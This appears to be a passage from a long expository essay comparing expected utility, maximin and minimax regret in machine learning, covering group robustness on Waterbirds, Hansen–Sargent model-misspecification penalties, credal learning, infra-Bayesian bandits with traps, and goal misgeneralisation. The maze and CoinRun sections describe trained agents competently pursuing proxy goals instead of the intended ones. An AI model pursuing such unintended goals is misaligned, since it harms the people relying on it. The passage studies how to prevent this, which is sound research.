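Delzer and Bender made the test harder by using very little data and keeping the misleading correlation in the validation set, the images that developers use to choose settings. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and balanced last-layer retraining. The most consistent method adds altered images that show which change would flip the network's answer. But the validation sets held so few minority images that tuning was unreliable for many methods. The original Waterbirds experiments avoided this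 problem because their validation set held 133 waterbirds on land, more than the training set did. At the training proportions it would have held about 13, and one image would have changed the measured accuracy on that group by almost 8 points.

### A penalty in place of a boundary

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent arrived at a related rule by a different route. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001), they studied households and policymakers who recognise that their models are only approximations. Such an agent has a reference distribution $p_0$ but considers every other distribution too, with a penalty that grows with its relative entropy from $p_0$. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, write the value of an act as

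$$V_\lambda(a)=\min_p\big\{EU_p(a)+\lambda R(p\,\|\,p_0)\big\}=-\lambda\ln\sum_s p_0(s)\,e^{-u(a,s)/\lambda}.$$

The first expression is their definition, and solving the minimisation gives the second. A low $\lambda$ puts a small penalty on distant distributions, which makes the agent more cautious. As $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches expected utility.

Suppose the food importer's reference probability of contamination is 0.1. Inspecting is worth 60 in both states, so its value stays at 60 for every $\lambda$.

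| Penalty parameter $\lambda$ | Contamination probability at the minimum | Value of shipping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (expected utility) | 0.10 | 90 | Ship |
| 50 | 0.45 | 75.3 | Ship |
| 20 | 0.94 | 44.9 | Inspect |

At $\lambda=50$, the minimum is at a contamination probability of 0.45, where shipping has an expected utility of 54.9. The penalty adds 20.4 because 0.45 is far from 0.1, so the importer still ships. The importer switches to inspection when $\lambda$ falls below about 29.

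The penalised value gives a guarantee under every distribution, which the maximin value does not. By definition, the expected utility of an act under any $p$ is at least $V_\lambda(a)-\lambda R(p\,\|\,p_0)$. If the contamination rate were 0.8, the bound for shipping at $\lambda=50$ would be 7.2, and the true average would be 20.

But with a single reference distribution, the rule ranks acts exactly as expected utility would after replacing each utility $u$ with $-e^{-u/\lambda}$. It therefore can't produce Ellsberg's pattern for someone whose reference probabilities for the three colours are equal. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) points out that this is because the penalty treats all kinds of error alike, and proposes ruling out some distributions completely and penalising the rest. For Ellsberg's urn, this means excluding every distribution in which the chance of red is not 1/3.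 The red bet is then worth 1/3 and the blue bet less, so the rule now produces Ellsberg's pattern.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combine the penalty with a credal set, for agents who have several models and doubt all of them. Suppose the contamination rate in the importer's models ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. Under maximin expected utility, the importer ships, and the lowest expected utility of shipping is 70. With a penalty parameter of 50 around each model, the lowest value of shipping falls to 46.5, and the importer inspects instead.

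Someone still has to choose $\lambda$. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use the statistical theory of detection, which measures how easily the available data could distinguish the reference model from a feared alternative. Suppose the importer has records of 20 shipments, two of them contaminated. If the contamination rate had been 0.45, the chance of two or fewer contaminated shipments would have been about 1 in 1,000. The records therefore count against the alternative that determines the value at $\lambda=50$, and support a higher $\lambda$. They limit doubt about the old rate, but not about a later change.

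Economists have also questioned whether the neighbourhood of a single model is wide enough. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes a 2003 paper by Levin and Williams, who warned that robustness within such a neighbourhood "may be somewhat illusory" because policymakers face much greater uncertainty about models. It also reports that different ways of describing uncertainty led to opposite advice. In one well-known analysis, uncertainty makes a central bank respond less strongly, while robust control often makes it respond more strongly.

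### Learning the set from data

Recent machine-learning methods use the data to set the size of the credal set. Jo and colleagues allow for changes within groups as well as between them by drawing a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ around each group, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. For Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. The developer still has to choose $\varepsilon$, but the smallest group always gets the largest radius because its distribution is the least certain.

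Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, calculate a separate set for every new case. A trained network represents each case by a list of features. Their method counts the training cases with similar features, giving closer ones more weight, and takes the class proportions among them as the best estimate $\hat p$. If the weighted count is $e$, the set starts from all distributions $p$ with

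$$R(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the lowest acceptable ratio of the likelihood of the nearby cases under $p$ to their likelihood under $\hat p$. Suppose 10% of the shipments similar to a new one were contaminated and $\alpha=0.05$. With a count of 100, the highest contamination probability in the set is 0.19, so maximin expected utility selects shipping. With a count of 10, the highest probability is 0.45, so the rule selects inspection. The choice changes at a count of about 13.

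Löhr and colleagues then apply maximin to the part of each loss above a threshold, so the rule concentrates on very bad outcomes. With other settings, the rule becomes ordinary maximin expected utility or Wald's rule, which considers only the worst outcome. They report that, in tests on classification, distribution shift and learning by trial and error, the method reliably avoided catastrophic decisions and gave up little average performance. Its weakness is that it relies on the features a network supplies. If those features mostly describe the background, a waterbird on land will have many landbirds near it, and the set will be narrow and centred on the wrong answer.

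*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) builds the credal set from named possibilities instead. For example, two hospitals and three radiologists give six combinations of a patient population and a way of labelling scans. The set contains these six distributions and all their mixtures. For any model, the worst case is one of the six, so training needs no radius. If the hospital is fixed, the size of the set equals the highest disagreement rate between any two radiologists, which the developer can measure.

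A change of environment can expose an existing disagreement. Suppose two radiologists disagree about every scan from an older machine and agree about the rest. If older machines produce 2% of the scans at one hospital and 40% at another, their disagreement looks minor at the first hospital but is serious at the second. Training against the worst distribution in a set can allow for this only if someone thought to include the second hospital in the set.

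### Whether the choice of set is arbitrary

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested how much the choice of groups matters. In one of their four datasets, a model has to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected training images so that a pacemaker usually appeared when there was fluid, and the link was stronger for one sex than for the other. The test images had no such link. A model trained in the ordinary way was 89.8% accurate on images like the training data, but 65.9% accurate on the test images.

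On images that resembled the training data, accuracy differed between the sexes by 11.6 points, and pacemakers caused the difference. If a developer responds by training with the sexes as groups, no mixture of men and women can remove the link between pacemakers and fluid, but a mixture of groups defined by pacemaker and diagnosis can. On average across the experiments, accuracy in the worse-off of two groups like the sexes was 70.5% with ordinary training, 69.4% when training used those same two groups, 69.3% when it used random groups, and 77.9% when it used groups defined by the class and the misleading cue. Group DRO and equal sampling produced similar results.

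So a badly chosen set can be worse than none, and a difference in accuracy between two groups doesn't justify using them to define the set. But the set doesn't have to be exactly right. Splitting useful groups more finely made little difference, and mislabelling more than 10% of the group annotations reduced the benefit without eliminating it. In an earlier test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. The developer has to know roughly which correlation might break, but not how often it will.

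### Whether the result is too pessimistic

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4%, but average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Whether that is better overall depends on how common the worst group will be when the classifier is used. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for every model, the other three groups keep their relative proportions, and all errors are equally bad, then each model is best over a different range of values for the share of images that show waterbirds on land.

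| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Best when waterbirds on land make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | less than 8% |
| Equal group sampling | 95.1% | 88.0% | 8% to 33% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | more than 33% |

The 33% boundary is rough, because the worst-group figures have standard errors of more than one percentage point. If a developer thinks the share has an 80% chance of staying at 1.2% and a 20% chance of rising to 50%, the expected share is 11%. This is below the boundary, so the developer should use equal sampling to maximise expected utility.

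If the share could be anything from 0 to 100%, maximin selects group DRO, which is the better model only if waterbirds on land become far more common than in the training data. If the developer can rule out a share above 20%, maximin selects equal sampling, whose lowest accuracy over that range is 93.7%, compared with 93.1% for group DRO and 90.7% for ordinary training. Minimax regret selects equal sampling for both ranges. The criticism that maximin is too pessimistic is fair when the set includes every possible mixture, as group DRO's does, but weaker when the set reflects what the developer knows about where the model will be used.

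## A mouse in a maze: expected return against minimax regret in training

A classifier that relies on backgrounds gives wrong answers when the backgrounds change. A program that learns to act can also fail by competently pursuing a goal its developers never wanted. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze, but in use it can be anywhere. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner therefore does very well in training but can fail in use.

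Reinforcement learning trains the mouse by adjusting its policy (a rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward. The usual aim is the highest average return, or total reward, over the training mazes. This is expected utility maximisation with the training frequencies as the probabilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this aim with minimax regret.

### Goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent can reach much worse states.

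Researchers trained one agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were consistent with both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines", so they did not determine which goal the agent would learn.

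More varied training can help, but a developer can't assume that a little variety will be enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a clue until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

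### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a level as a complete maze, with its walls, cheese and starting position. The mouse receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and each step of delay multiplies this reward by 0.999. A policy's regret in a level is how far its expected return falls below that of the best policy for that level.

The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal has a return on the true goal more than $C$ below the best possible. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can satisfy the proxy goal by going to the corner and staying there, without reaching the cheese.

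Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. The danger is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. This change in share resembles covariate shift. A mouse that looks for the cheese does not need to change its policy when the mazes change.

### The two theorems

Suppose distinguishing levels make up 1% of training and all returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner gets the best possible return in 99% of levels and loses at most 1 in the rest, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it can stop at this one. If 90% of the levels the mouse meets after training are distinguishing, with $C=0.8$, the same policy's average return can fall short of the best by more than $0.9\times0.8=0.72$.

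The first theorem generalises this example. If $\alpha$ is at most the tolerance $\varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training return is perfect for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find this policy, since other policies within the tolerance go to the cheese.

Minimax regret here compares policies by their largest average regret under any distribution of levels. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be best in every level, which makes the smallest possible largest regret 0. By the second theorem, a policy within 0.02 of that minimum has an average regret of at most 0.02 under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. The corner policy isn't within 0.02, because its regret is above 0.8 in some levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove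 the theorem's converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the search for bad levels is imperfect. If the search always finds a distribution whose regret is within 0.05 of the largest, the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.07.

The two theorems use the same tolerance, but it is much stricter in the second. An average shortfall of 0.02 allows complete failure in 1% of levels, which a maximum regret of 0.02 rules out. This difference would disappear if training could maximise exactly. There are finitely many levels, so if the training distribution gives every level some probability, a policy with the best possible average return must be best in every level. The first theorem is therefore an argument against approximate maximisation on a distribution that gives little probability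 to the levels that matter, not against expected utility as a rule of choice.

A developer who maximises expected utility can also allow for the change directly. If the developer has a credence of 0.2 that every level in use will be distinguishing, training should use a mixture in which about a fifth of the levels are distinguishing. A corner policy that lost 0.8 in each of those levels would lose at least 0.16 on average, far more than the tolerance. But the developer has to anticipate that the cheese might be moved. Minimax regret doesn't require a credence about this, but it does require a set of levels that includes distinguishing ones and a way to find them.

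### Searching for levels with high regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that uses regret to generate training levels. The paper matched three ways of choosing levels to three decision rules. Domain randomisation draws levels from a fixed distribution, and when that distribution is uniform, this corresponds to treating all possibilities as equally likely. An adversary that picks the levels where the agent earns least corresponds to maximin. The paper's own method corresponds to minimax regret.

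The method uses a second agent to estimate the regret. The adversary generates a maze, both agents attempt it, and the adversary's reward is the second agent's return minus the first's. The adversary therefore gains from mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't, but not from impossible mazes, where both agents get 0. As the first agent improves, the adversary has to find harder mazes.

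Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two later methods that store levels in a buffer:

1. Prioritised level replay draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates the regret of the current policy on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. It trains the agent only on the stored levels.
2. ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, the edits to the cheese mazes could move walls or the mouse's starting position but not the cheese, so they could copy distinguishing levels but not create them from ordinary ones.

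Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. One version of the experiments calculated that return exactly with a graph algorithm, which is practical only in simple environments. The other estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

### Results in three grid worlds

The three environments were 13-by-13 grids with randomly placed walls. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with additional runs at 0 and 1.

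| Environment | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests | About 10% |

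Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomisation still did well on the usual levels. On distinguishing levels they earned little true reward but scored well on the proxy goal, so they failed because they pursued the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill.

In Cheese in the Corner, both regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, whichever estimate they used, and some versions succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was very robust in all three environments at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000. Level replay with estimated regret was the least robust. When training included no distinguishing levels, the adversaries had none to store or copy, but ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese.

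Extra computation doesn't seem to fully explain the regret-based methods' advantage when distinguishing levels were very rare. These methods took about twice as long to run on the cheese mazes, but in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation trained for 1,500 million steps still didn't match what most regret-based versions achieved within 200 million. Longer training did help domain randomisation when distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the total.

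The way the input represented the maze also affected how likely the mouse was to learn the proxy goal. In the main experiments, the input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When each appeared once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Repeating the dish's position made domain randomisation much more likely to produce dish-seekers but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

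In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why a simple wrong goal can last so long. They trained a mouse on a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls, placing the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of levels. Early in training, the mouse typically moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. In many runs it next headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese.

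Their theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner that trades regret against complexity. Suppose a simple policy has $\delta G$ more regret than a complex one, and the complex policy is higher by $\delta\lambda$ on their measure of complexity. The learner prefers the simple policy until the number of runs $n$ satisfies

$$\frac{n}{\log n}>\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

If distinguishing levels become ten times rarer, the corner policy's extra regret falls about tenfold. If the difference in complexity stays the same, the learner then needs somewhat more than ten times as many runs to give up that policy. An adversary that plays distinguishing levels more often raises $\delta G$, so the learner gives up the policy after fewer runs. We don't yet know how closely this learner matches real training, but the measured complexity did rise sharply at each new stage, as the theory predicts.

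The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach one object and then, in many cases, a second. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even features that the second object lacked. So if a developer discovers the distinguishing levels late, some further training may not fully remove the old goal.

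### Biased estimates in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return in them by chance. Suppose the best route opens three chests, for a return of nearly 3, but the agent has never opened more than one. Its true regret is about 2, but the estimate is about 0 because the agent's current return equals the highest it has achieved. The adversary then discards the levels it should keep. ACCEL did even worse than level replay, probably because its edits gave it more ways to follow the misleading estimates.

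This is a serious limitation because exact regret can't be calculated in most environments of practical interest. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that the calculation requires the optimal policy for each level, so practical methods use proxies. Its method chooses levels by learnability, favouring those the agent solves some of the time but hasn't mastered. This may teach skills well, but its effect on goal misgeneralisation is less clear. If a mouse never reaches cheese outside the corner, levels with cheese elsewhere have a learnability of zero, although their regret is high.

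### Why maximin return fails here

An adversary could avoid estimating the best return by picking the levels where the mouse earns least. This is maximin expected utility over all distributions of levels, and it fails badly in the maze. Suppose every successful run is worth 1 and walls sometimes enclose the cheese completely.

| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese walled off | Lowest return | Largest regret |
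|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three policies have the same lowest return, so maximin does not rank the first above the others. A prior that puts all probability on a walled-off maze is a least favourable prior, and under it the mouse's actions don't affect its return. Such mazes don't affect the choice under minimax regret, because the best available return there is also 0 and every policy therefore has zero regret.

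The experimental results were consistent with this analysis. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced high regret with low return as the criterion for keeping a level, in most runs about 80% of the stored Cheese in the Corner levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting mice performed poorly even when the cheese was in the corner, probably because they spent most of their training in levels where they never received a reward.

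Removing the unsolvable levels would in principle make maximin work in Cheese in the Corner, because the best policy gets a return of at least about 0.88 in every solvable maze, and a mouse that ignored the cheese would get far less. It wouldn't be enough in Keys and Chests. If one level has a single reachable chest and another has three, a mouse that opens one chest in each can satisfy maximin, although its regret in the second level is about 2. Under maximin, the agent has no reason to do better in any level than the best it could do in the hardest one. Training against the worst group worked on Waterbirds partly because a good classifier can do well in all four groups.

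### What the guarantee assumes

The second theorem covers every shift within the space of levels, so the space must include levels that separate the goals. If the developer's simulator can only put cheese in the corner, no choice among its levels will reveal the problem. Generators that produce a wider range of levels would make this assumption easier to meet. *SPADE* (2026), for example, generates its own training environments and uses a form of regret to choose among them. But even a generator that produced many mazes would not reveal the problem if the cheese was always in the corner.

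The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels, which are the unusual cases a developer is least likely to have checked. Suppose a faulty sensor rewards the mouse for reaching the corner whenever the cheese is behind a wall. Ignoring the corner in those levels would produce high regret, so a regret-based adversary would select them and the mouse would learn to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels.

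The simple form of the guarantee also requires the mouse to see everything relevant about the level. Suppose some levels have two closed rooms, one of which holds the cheese, and the mouse can enter only one. Choosing a room by coin toss gives a regret of 0.5 whichever room holds the cheese, and no policy has a lower maximum regret. But a mouse that also fails half the time in mazes where it can see everything has the same maximum regret, so minimax regret permits that policy too.

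This can stop learning in practice. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out that once the agent reaches the lowest possible bound on regret, the adversary offers only levels where regret can't fall further. Their refinement chooses among the minimax regret policies by also requiring sensible behaviour in the other levels. In their experiments, an agent that used this refinement kept learning after ordinary minimax regret training had stalled.

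Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that measuring performance against the optimum, as regret does, can't distinguish a merely disappointing result from a catastrophe, even when the regret is known exactly. Suppose the best policy would gain 10 in one environment, where the agent gains 4, and 1 in another, where the agent loses 5. The regret is 6 in both, but only in the second would people have been better off without the agent. They therefore compare an agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, and measure how bad a loss is by how far it moves the world towards a state unrelated to human preferences.

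## A bandit with hidden traps: a wrong prior against a worst-case rule

In a bandit, a simpler learning problem than a maze, the agent pulls one of several arms each round, like the levers on a row of slot machines, and receives a reward that depends on the arm and on chance. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a bandit in which the arm that usually gives the higher reward might also, on rare occasions, lose the agent 1,000. Some agents maximised expected utility under a prior about this trap, and the prior was sometimes badly wrong. Another agent prepared for the worst case without assigning the trap a probability.

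### When none of the hypotheses is true

Most guarantees about how well a Bayesian agent will learn assume a grain of truth, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly and starts with a credence above zero. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains that an agent with a grain of truth will eventually predict accurately what happens under its own policy, though it may stay wrong about what would have happened under another.

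Under misspecification there is no such guarantee, and the result depends on how the truth differs from the hypotheses. In Gelb's example, an agent predicting coin tosses assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and starts with uniform credences about that bias. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, its credence in heads approaches one half. This misses the pattern, but it is the best approximation the hypotheses allow.

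Suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 2,047 tosses the agent has seen 1,365 heads, so its credence in heads is 0.667, and its credences about the bias have a standard deviation of only 0.01. The next 2,048 tosses are all tails. More data only makes the agent more confident, as it did for the clinic with the older scanner.

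Gelb argues that any agent in the real world is in this position, because the world contains the agent and is too complex for any hypothesis the agent could compute. A commenter on the post objects that an agent can sometimes identify a process it can't simulate. Suppose a process takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group whose members are all linked or the size of the largest group with no links. Both are hard to compute for large networks, but querying the process once with a fully linked network reveals which one it returns. The respondent accepts the example but calls such cases rare, and considers it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a learnable set of hypotheses containing an exact description of the universe.

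Other agents are a common source of misspecification. In another of Gelb's examples, a predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions and asks Bob one of them. Bob's credence in "yes" is one half for each. He can refuse to bet, or answer and gain $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. If Omega chose the question without regard to Bob's answers, betting would gain him 5 cents on average. But Omega can predict his answers, and if he would get either question wrong, it asks one that he would get wrong. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so betting loses him 47.5 cents on average.

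An agent that considers every way Omega might choose, and assumes the worst, refuses to bet. Bob would also refuse if he gave that worst case a credence above about 0.095. He loses money because none of his hypotheses allows the question to depend on the answer.

### Infra-Bayesianism

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) proposes a framework for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole environment. A hypothesis may describe only some regularity, such as "every other bit is a 0", and leave everything else open. It is therefore a set of probability functions. The agent evaluates each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set.

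So far this is maximin expected utility. What infra-Bayesianism adds is an update rule that keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its plan. As Aryal and colleagues describe it, each member of the set has a probability function $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. The value of a reward function $f$ under that member is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b,$$

and the agent takes the lowest such value. When an observation arrives, the agent updates every member in three steps:

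1. Keep only the part of $\lambda\mu$ that fits the observation.
2. Add to $b$ the expected reward, under the agent's plan, from the branches that the observation ruled out.
3. Shift and rescale all the values so that a certain reward of 0 is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change how the policies rank.

Diffractor and Kosoy show why the second step is necessary. You see a fair coin land, then say "heads" or "tails". You are in one of two environments and have no probabilities for them. In the first, you get a reward of 1 if your word matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, you get 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever you say. If it lands heads, you get 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

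When the coin lands tails, you should say "tails", because this helps in the first environment and does no harm in the second. Suppose you plan to do that, and the coin lands heads.

| What you say after seeing heads | First environment | Second environment | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads", ignoring the other branch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails", ignoring the other branch | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Heads", with the offset | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
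| "Tails", with the offset | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The offsets are what the tails branch was worth before the toss, 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The two words tie if you leave the offsets out, but including them gives the same values as the complete plans had before the toss, so you say "tails", as you would have planned.

The rule also handles the two urns from Bradley and Steele's example, where a maximin agent would pay to avoid learning which urn a marble came from. Let $t$ be the proportion of black marbles in urn X, and suppose the agent plans to bet on black whichever urn it learns about. After it learns that the urn is X, betting is worth

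$$\tfrac12(4t-1)+\tfrac12(3-4t)=1$$

for every $t$, while declining is worth $\tfrac12(3-4t)$, which can be as low as −0.5. The agent bets as planned and has no reason to pay for ignorance.

The disadvantage is that the agent's choice now depends on branches it knows didn't happen. If the agent had planned to decline after learning that the urn was Y, the offset would be zero, and it would decline after learning X too. Two agents with the same evidence and available bets can therefore choose differently. Anyone who agrees with Elga that Sally's earlier refusal of a bet can't affect what she should do now will also object to this.

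If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every act, so it can't affect the choice and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four standard bandits. Their infra-Bayesian agent, given a set with one member, made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

### Two arms with known ranges

They then gave the agent a range of possible probabilities for each arm. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism chooses both probabilities again before every pull, so past rewards don't help predict the next one.

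The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, because that arm's lowest expected reward is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. The agent's regret is at most 0.3 per pull, when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that pulls arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per pull, when the probabilities are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2.

The Bayesian agents in this test had priors that put all their credence on one corner of the allowed region. Only one of the four corners, 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, favours arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior over the region would select arm 2, as the worst-case rule does. They correctly point out that the ranges alone don't give a Bayesian agent a prior, but a Bayesian who treats the two ranges the same way, for example by using both midpoints, will pull arm 2. The test shows that an agent with an odd prior can do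 badly, which a defender of expected utility would accept.

The infra-Bayesian agent also never learns here. It would keep pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 gave more reward over a thousand pulls. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because a hostile mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. But if the probabilities are fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 per pull on average for as long as it plays, while a Bayesian with some credence in a stable mechanism would eventually switch.

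### The trap

In the main experiment, the agents can learn. At the start of each run, one arm is randomly chosen to pay 1 with probability 0.7, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. The world is also randomly set to be safe or risky. An agent in a risky world has a small probability of losing 1,000 each time it pulls the better-paying arm.

All the agents start with equal credences about which arm pays more. The Bayesian agents also have a credence that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent treats that question as ambiguous. The agents in the table are greedy, meaning they always pull the arm that currently looks best. The benchmark for regret is the best policy for someone who knows everything about the world.

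| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 0.99 in risk | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 0.01 in risk | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, credence 0.01 in risk | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian with the right prior, because it almost always pulled the arm with the lower reward. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts as if it were true. In mostly risky worlds, this lowered the median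 regret of the Bayesian with the wrong prior only to 595.2.

We can work out the trap's probability from the regrets. The highest values, 960 and 40, are 100 pulls at 9.6 and 0.4 each. If the trap springs with probability $p$, the better-paying arm is worth $0.7-1000p$ per pull in a risky world, while the other arm is worth 0.3. The other arm is better by 9.6 when $p=0.01$, so the trap springs once in 100 pulls on average.

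Aryal and colleagues call the credence of 0.01 severely misspecified, but one of the agent's hypotheses describes the risky world exactly, so its prior has a grain of truth, although it is very inaccurate. The agent discovers the truth at the first catastrophe. If each pull has a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one within 69 pulls is about half. That is close to the 63.5 pulls of the trapped arm that the median regret implies. Until then, each pull without a catastrophe makes the agent slightly more confident that the world is safe. A guarantee that the agent will learn eventually does little to protect it, because it learns the truth by losing 1,000.

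### How accurate the prior has to be

Let $c$ be the agent's credence that the world is risky. Avoiding the better-paying arm saves 9.6 per pull if the world is risky and costs 0.4 per pull if it is safe. For a single pull, the two choices are equally good when

$$9.6\,c=0.4\,(1-c),\qquad c=0.04.$$

A greedy Bayesian with a credence of 0.05 would therefore at first make the same choices as one with a credence of 0.99. In worlds that are risky 99% of the time, 0.05 is far too low, but the agent, like the factory manager, only needs an estimate on the right side of the threshold. If the probability of the trap springing were also unknown, the agent could combine the two uncertainties into an overall credence in a catastrophe on the next pull, and avoid the arm whenever that credence was above 1 in 2,500.

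The threshold rises if the agent plans further ahead, because it can try the arm with the higher reward and stop after the first catastrophe. Suppose it already knows which arm that is. It can either avoid that arm throughout, which forgoes 0.4 of reward per pull in a safe world, or pull it until a catastrophe occurs.

| Pulls in the run | Regret of avoiding the arm if the world is safe | Expected regret of trying it if the world is risky | Break-even credence in risk |
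|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 40 | 609 | 0.06 |
| 2,400 | 960 | 960 | 0.50 |
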